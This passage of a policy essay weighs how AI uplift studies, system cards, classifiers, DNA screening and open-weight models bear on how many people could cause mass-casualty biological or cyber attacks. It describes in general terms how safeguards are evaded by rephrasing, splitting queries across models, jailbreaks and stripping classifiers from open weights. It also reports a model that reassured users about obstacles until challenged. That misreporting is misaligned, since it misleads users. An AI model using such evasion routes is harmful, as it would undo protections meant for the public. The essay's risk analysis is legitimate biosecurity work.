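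The burden of input controls depends on the input. Controlling glass would mean searching every home, whereas under DNA screening researchers would lose some privacy and occasionally have to explain an order. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, technologists and former officials, calls for mandatory DNA screening and describes it as one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI assistance and $14.04 with a human reviewer. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

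Preventive policing is the most intrusive of the four options, and it becomes much more intrusive as it gets closer to catching every plotter. In the previous section's example, software screens 8 billion people for 8,000 plotters. The next table shows how many innocent people that software would flag if the aim were the same 10,000-fold reduction in harm.

| Other measures that achieve a tenfold cut | Share of attempts the police must stop | Innocent people flagged |
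|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | about 360 million |
| One | 99.9% | about 80 million |
| Two | 99% | about 8 million |
| Three | 90% | about 140,000 |

The first steps towards reliable policing cause far fewer false alarms than the last ones. Three modest measures outside policing would spare more than 99.9% of the innocent people whom the police would otherwise flag.

Scarce inputs could reduce the burden further by making holders easier to identify. If a weapon required a licensed material with 100,000 registered users, the police could concentrate on them and leave the other 8 billion people alone. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they would flag about 100 innocent people. They would miss anyone who got the material illegally, so they would also have to look for thefts and unlicensed suppliers, but they wouldn't have to look inside every home.

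## Where AI places the world on the curve

How well any of these measures would work depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe alone. That number rises as the requirements for mass destruction fall, and skill is the requirement that AI seems most likely to reduce. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Evidence on uplift is growing quickly, but most of the careful experiments tested models that are now more than a year old.

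### Bringing ability and motive together

Amodei's January 2026 essay builds on a warning from 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and protected information. He expected the dangerous technologies of the new century to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, which would put them within reach of individuals and small groups.

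Amodei adds that the ability and the motive to commit mass murder may even be negatively correlated. A disturbed loner may have the motive but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that an AI system could guide an ordinary person through the whole process over weeks or months, correcting mistakes along the way. The loner would then be able to release a plague too.

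Suppose 10,000 experts can make a catastrophic weapon, and each has a yearly chance p of one in ten million of attempting an attack. That is one attempt every thousand years on average. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 100 million novices, whose p is one in a million. The table compares these two groups with two variations.

| Who can make the weapon | p | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
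| 10,000 experts | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| 100 million novices with AI | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| The same novices, if they were as restrained as the experts | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 100,000 trained scientists with AI | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |

The novices make 100,000 times as many attempts as the experts, mostly because there are 10,000 times as many of them. Their weaker restraint adds only a factor of ten. Amodei's claim about the character of experts is hard to check, since it relies on a few famous cases, and Aum Shinrikyo had no trouble recruiting scientists. But even if the novices were as restrained as the experts, there would still be ten attempts a year.

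The last row describes an AI system that helps only trained scientists. Such a system would be far less dangerous than one that helped everyone, but AI may help scientists before it helps others. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The scientists may have meant no harm, because legitimate research can look much the same.

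The table also assumes that everyone in it would succeed. If AI only raises a novice's chance of success, the effect depends on the starting chance. Suppose 100 novices try each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance without AI. On average, one would succeed every century, and tripling their chances would make that one every 33 years. If each had a 1 in 10 chance without AI, tripling it would raise successes from 10 a year to 30. Uplift studies usually report a ratio such as "three times as likely", but nobody has a good estimate of the starting chance for a complete attack.

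### What novices could do with the models of 2025

Amodei writes that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cites figures from earlier studies that fit this estimate. In one controlled trial, Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70.

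The same list contains several null results. In a 2024 exercise, researchers randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan an attack with or without a language model, and the model made no significant difference. A trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts also found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory trial with only eight participants. With groups this small, even a large effect could easily go unnoticed.

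The main finding of the largest laboratory experiment so far was also a null result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models of the time, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for a demanding biological project.

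Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

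Because so few people finished, the trial can't rule out the effect Amodei describes. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. So, after seeing the data, they combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which easily includes a doubling but ends just short of a tripling.

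Small gains at each step could compound over a long project. If people had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of ten independent steps, only about one in 1,000 would complete all ten. Raising each chance to 70%, a 1.4-fold gain, would make it about one in 35. But the trial shows no sign of compounding. For the three main tasks together, the model's estimate was a gain of about 1.3-fold, roughly the same as for a single task. One possible reason is that people who succeed at one step are likely to be good at the others too, so the steps are not independent.

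The result for work done entirely on a computer was very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI outscored the experts, though the experts were at some disadvantage because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models on their own often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

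The two experiments used similar models, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. An attacker needs both, so becoming four times as good at planning helps little if the laboratory work still fails.

However, poor hands-on skill did not cause all of the failures in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the notebooks and AI conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial. One task began with choices that a person could make by analyzing data on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made a suitable choice. The notebooks showed that only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Their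 success rate at the hands-on part was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% that the original figures implied.

The language models had often given the others bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If everyone who reached that stage had received good advice and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it is a reason to expect a larger effect in a repeat of the trial with current models.

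### How companies and governments judge newer models

Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of that size with the models of 2026. The best evidence on those models comes mostly from the companies that sell them, in the system cards they publish with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It meets the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

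Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting the lower threshold, which it calls a cautious assumption because it is hard to be fully confident either way, but concluded that the model does not meet the higher one. Specialists who worked with the model rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, and one of the three chemists gave it 0. The model made errors of scale, guessed at figures and reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, so novices would probably benefit less than a test of the model alone would suggest.

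Another exercise in the same document supports the idea that trained scientists gain first. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had biologists from other fields. With the model's help, the generalists did almost as well as the specialists, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. AI may therefore be enabling many more biologists to do specialized work, even if it cannot yet do as much for the general public.

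Later models have not changed this assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same judgment on both thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar findings about the models released in November. No plan in that round of testing scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the higher threshold has not been met but doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

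The higher threshold now gets most of the attention. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 evidence, explains that Anthropic already assumes its models can help people with known weapons, so it mainly tests whether the models can replace or speed up experts. That makes sense for a company deciding what safeguards to add. But the number of holders depends far more on the lower threshold, where people with ordinary science degrees might number in the tens of millions, and Anthropic's assumption about that threshold is a precaution rather than a measurement.

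Some companies compare a new model with what is already available. Reflection tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was small, involved no laboratory work, and produced no statistically significant results. This kind of comparison is reasonable for a single release, since a model that adds nothing to existing risks does little harm, but a long series of them could hide a large change. If each of ten releases raised the chance of a successful attack by 15% over the one before, the chance would roughly quadruple.

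EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the head of Britain's domestic security service warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The government's AI Security Institute had found that models were getting better at answering biology questions, but that those it tested still struggled to complete a complex design from start to finish. Most other evidence also shows models doing better on separate questions than on whole projects.

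### Cyberattacks

Individuals' reach has grown most visibly in computer crime. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some on a large scale and some as espionage for a state. He expects AI to become the main way of carrying out such attacks.

The models are also improving fast. In its September system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 its strongest model so far in cybersecurity. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported, although the company saw no sign that it could invent new kinds of attack. Some of this ability is available to everyone because defenders need it too. Even the general-release version of Mythos 5.1 will search a program's source code for weaknesses.

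The number of people able to attack has therefore grown much faster in cyber than in biology, but each attack does far less harm. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion a year, so it would take about 35 million such attacks a year to do damage equal to half of it, roughly Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The comparison is crude, because recovery costs are not the same as lost output and one attack on a system that many others depend on could do far more harm than average. Still, almost none of the people who can now extort money from a company are holders in the sense used here.

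Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them if they invest enough. A capable AI model can find a weakness in a program as easily for its owner as for an attacker, but the owner still has to fix it and get everyone to install the patch.

### Whether ability would lead to attacks

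A common objection to the argument about biology is that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practicing and watching others. Hong and colleagues' main result supports this objection, and so does the participants' preference for videos. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so it would be unwise to rely on inexperience for protection. They write for SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological attacks, and have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. The reanalysis of the trial partly supports them, since bad advice caused many of the failures that had looked like clumsiness.

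Hong and colleagues also made some things easier than they would be in reality. They provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention, and screening of orders could stop some attackers. But a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial's rules forbade.

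Amodei thinks the best objection is that lone attackers may not want to carry out a biological attack. Most of them are disturbed people who act unpredictably. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months of patient work, even with an AI system explaining each step.

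The need for patience could greatly reduce the number of attempts. If only one in 100 of the novices who wanted to attack had the patience to finish, the 100 attempts a year in the earlier example would fall to one. But patience might matter less as AI does more of the work, and some attackers are very patient. Amodei cites the September 11 hijackers, who spent a long time preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious over several years and millions of people. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect fewer than 100 attempts a year, though it gives little reason to expect none.

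A broader objection is that people take a long time to learn to use a new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They say AI methods improve faster than people can turn them into useful applications and adopt them. They also warn that the abilities that are easiest to test are often the least like real work. A model can pass a bar exam without being able to practice law, and experiments with professionals usually find modest benefits. The gap between the two biology experiments fits this pattern.

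But slow adoption protects society less from lone attackers than from most other changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are mainly about hospitals, factories and firms, which have to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and reorganize their work. A person planning an attack doesn't have to do any of this, but the institutions that would install air filters or approve vaccines do, so defenses might spread more slowly than the ability to attack.

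Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defenses against misuse outside the AI models themselves. A model asked to help write a persuasive email often has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on spam filters and other protections at the receiving end. More generally, they favor resilience, or making society better able to absorb harm, over drastic restrictions on AI. Resilience works well against harms that society can survive, such as most fraud and computer crime, but it is much less reassuring when the first successful attack could kill millions. Amodei also supports defenses such as clean air and rapid vaccines, but like Barnett and Scher, he thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, and he expects prevention to be the main protection until that changes.

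### Who controls access

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet depends on a company that can refuse to answer, keep records and close the account, so a capable model need not give all its users the ability to cause mass destruction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

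The main technical safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that detects dangerous conversations and blocks them. Like AI surveillance, it mostly flags harmless people, because almost everyone who asks about biology is harmless. Suppose 100 million people do so and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier that blocked 99% of the planners and wrongly blocked 1% of the others would inconvenience about a million people, or roughly 10,000 for every planner it stopped. No decent government could detain that many people, but refusing to answer a question does much less harm than an arrest, so a company can accept a far higher rate of false alarms.

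Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a skilled attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. This also shut out people with ordinary questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%, but still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either research or an attack.

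A long project gives the classifier many chances to stop an attacker. If it caught only half of the dangerous questions, and an attacker needed answers to 20 of them, about one attacker in a million would get all 20 at the first attempt. That calculation assumes that the classifier's success on each question is independent of the others, but people can rephrase a question, divide it between several companies' models, or find a jailbreak, which is a general trick for getting around the safeguards. A published jailbreak can help everyone at once. Amodei says that all models can be jailbroken but that Anthropic's classifiers have generally held up well, even against sophisticated attempts.

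This protection is also largely voluntary. The classifiers account for almost 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a company could save money by removing them. Amodei compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping the safeguard but all of them are worse off if everyone does. Governments can intervene. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that earlier Fable and Mythos models were temporarily withdrawn on government orders. A government can order a withdrawal only while a company still controls the model.

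Open-weight models remove that control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The user can switch off a classifier or retrain the model to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best hosted ones, so the companies' control is more like a delay than a permanent barrier. Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling was for the models of mid-2025. That level of ability would still be out of public reach in December 2026 only if open-weight models were almost a year and a half behind.

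Distillation could shorten the delay. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers, which is much easier than discovering how to build the stronger model independently. Safeguards help a little, because a model that refuses to discuss dangerous biology gives no answers about it to copy. But general skill in reasoning and planning would still pass to the new model, which could then learn biology from published papers. Stealing a hosted model's weights would remove the delay altogether, so Anthropic lists protection against theft among its safeguards.

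Even a short delay helps if people use it to work on defense. During the delay, governments can see roughly what will soon be available to everyone, which they could not have known in the easy-nukes story. But a delay of some months is short compared with the time public policy takes. The new American rules on DNA screening, for example, will take almost a year to take full effect.

### Whether AI could make bargaining possible again

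AI might also help with negotiation, since AI agents could talk to millions of people at once. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a conversation in which the agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 would cost $1.20. One with each of the world's 8 billion people would cost about $10 billion, roughly a thousandth of what it would cost to pay everyone $1,000 a year.

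Easier communication would not solve the problem of private information, because Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem applies to every voluntary scheme, however fast or clever the negotiator. People could even use their own AI agents to make exaggerated claims more convincing.

An AI system that could determine what people really needed would change this, but it would have to be almost perfect. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 holders needed the larger payment. If the system were right about 90% of the holders, it would offer too little to about 50 of them, and they would refuse. It would also need detailed information about everyone's private life, which would make it hard to distinguish from mass surveillance.

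AI could do more about broken promises. A government might put money or an amnesty under the control of a system that followed published rules and that no official could override. Holders would then have less reason to fear that the government would go back on its word. The same kind of system could enforce a promise never to pay for threats, as Lapan and Sandler hoped a constitutional amendment would. But if a claimant really could destroy a city and didn't believe the promise, or didn't care about money, the government would be unable to back down to save the city.

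An AI intermediary could also help a holder prove that a weapon was real without risking arrest. If both sides trusted the intermediary, it could inspect the evidence, confirm the claim and reveal nothing else. This would help an extortionist as much as someone who wanted to give up a weapon.

It is harder to bind the holder, since no contract can make a person forget how to build a weapon. But if the person depends on a hosted AI model for the ability, the company that runs it can take much of that ability away by ending their access, and can check that the account stays closed. Some holders who rely on AI could therefore give up their power in a way that an expert could not. This works only while they can't get the same help elsewhere. Once someone has a copy of an open-weight model, a promise to delete it is no easier to verify than a ransomware group's promise to delete stolen data.

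Better communication could make some problems worse. Today, hidden holders would find it hard to form the coalitions that break up agreements in the garbage game. AI agents would make this much easier if they could introduce holders anonymously and enforce contracts between them. AI could also make threats cheaper. In the earlier example of a government that makes 100 payments of $1 million a year, cutting the cost of a threat from $1,000 to $10 would raise the number of threats from 100,000 a year to 10 million.

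New people would also keep acquiring the ability to cause mass destruction. AI agents might persuade a few of them to seek help, and an agent that talked to everyone might notice a person in crisis sooner than a doctor or relative. But faster negotiation can't create a bargaining range with someone who prefers destruction to every available deal.

### Biology and cyber in December 2026

In biology, the people who could cause a catastrophe alone in December 2026 are probably still mostly trained scientists. A rough starting point is Esvelt's estimate that 30,000 people have the necessary skills. If they can all get the materials and p is one in a million, that implies one attempt every 33 years. If AI increased the number of capable people by the same factor as it improved novices' results, the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated would shorten the interval to about 24 years, and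 a threefold gain would shorten it to about 11.

The number of holders could be much higher, perhaps 10 million, if current models could reliably take someone with an ordinary science degree through the whole process and safeguards and screening did not stop them. With p at one in a million, that would mean ten attempts a year, and the chance of a year without any would be about one in 22,000. The lack of any known attack of this kind is strong evidence against that combination of figures, but not proof, because failed attempts can go unnoticed, as Aum Shinrikyo's did. There could also be 10 million holders and a much lower p. A year without a known attack is almost no help in telling whether the true rate is one attempt every 11 years or one every 1,000.

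This estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, and it could soon be out of date. A laboratory trial with current models, large enough to detect a doubling, would improve it most. A clear positive result for people without scientific training would mean the world had reached the steep part of the curve, where each further fall in cost adds millions of holders.

Very large numbers of people can already attack computer systems with AI's help, and many do, which puts cyber further along the curve in access. It is less far along in destructive power, because there is little sign that an individual could devastate civilization this way. The main uncertainty is how much damage one attack could do to systems on which many others depend. If AI sharply increased that damage before defenders had fixed the weaknesses, the number of people able to cause mass destruction could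 jump within months, because many people already have the tools and motives to attack.
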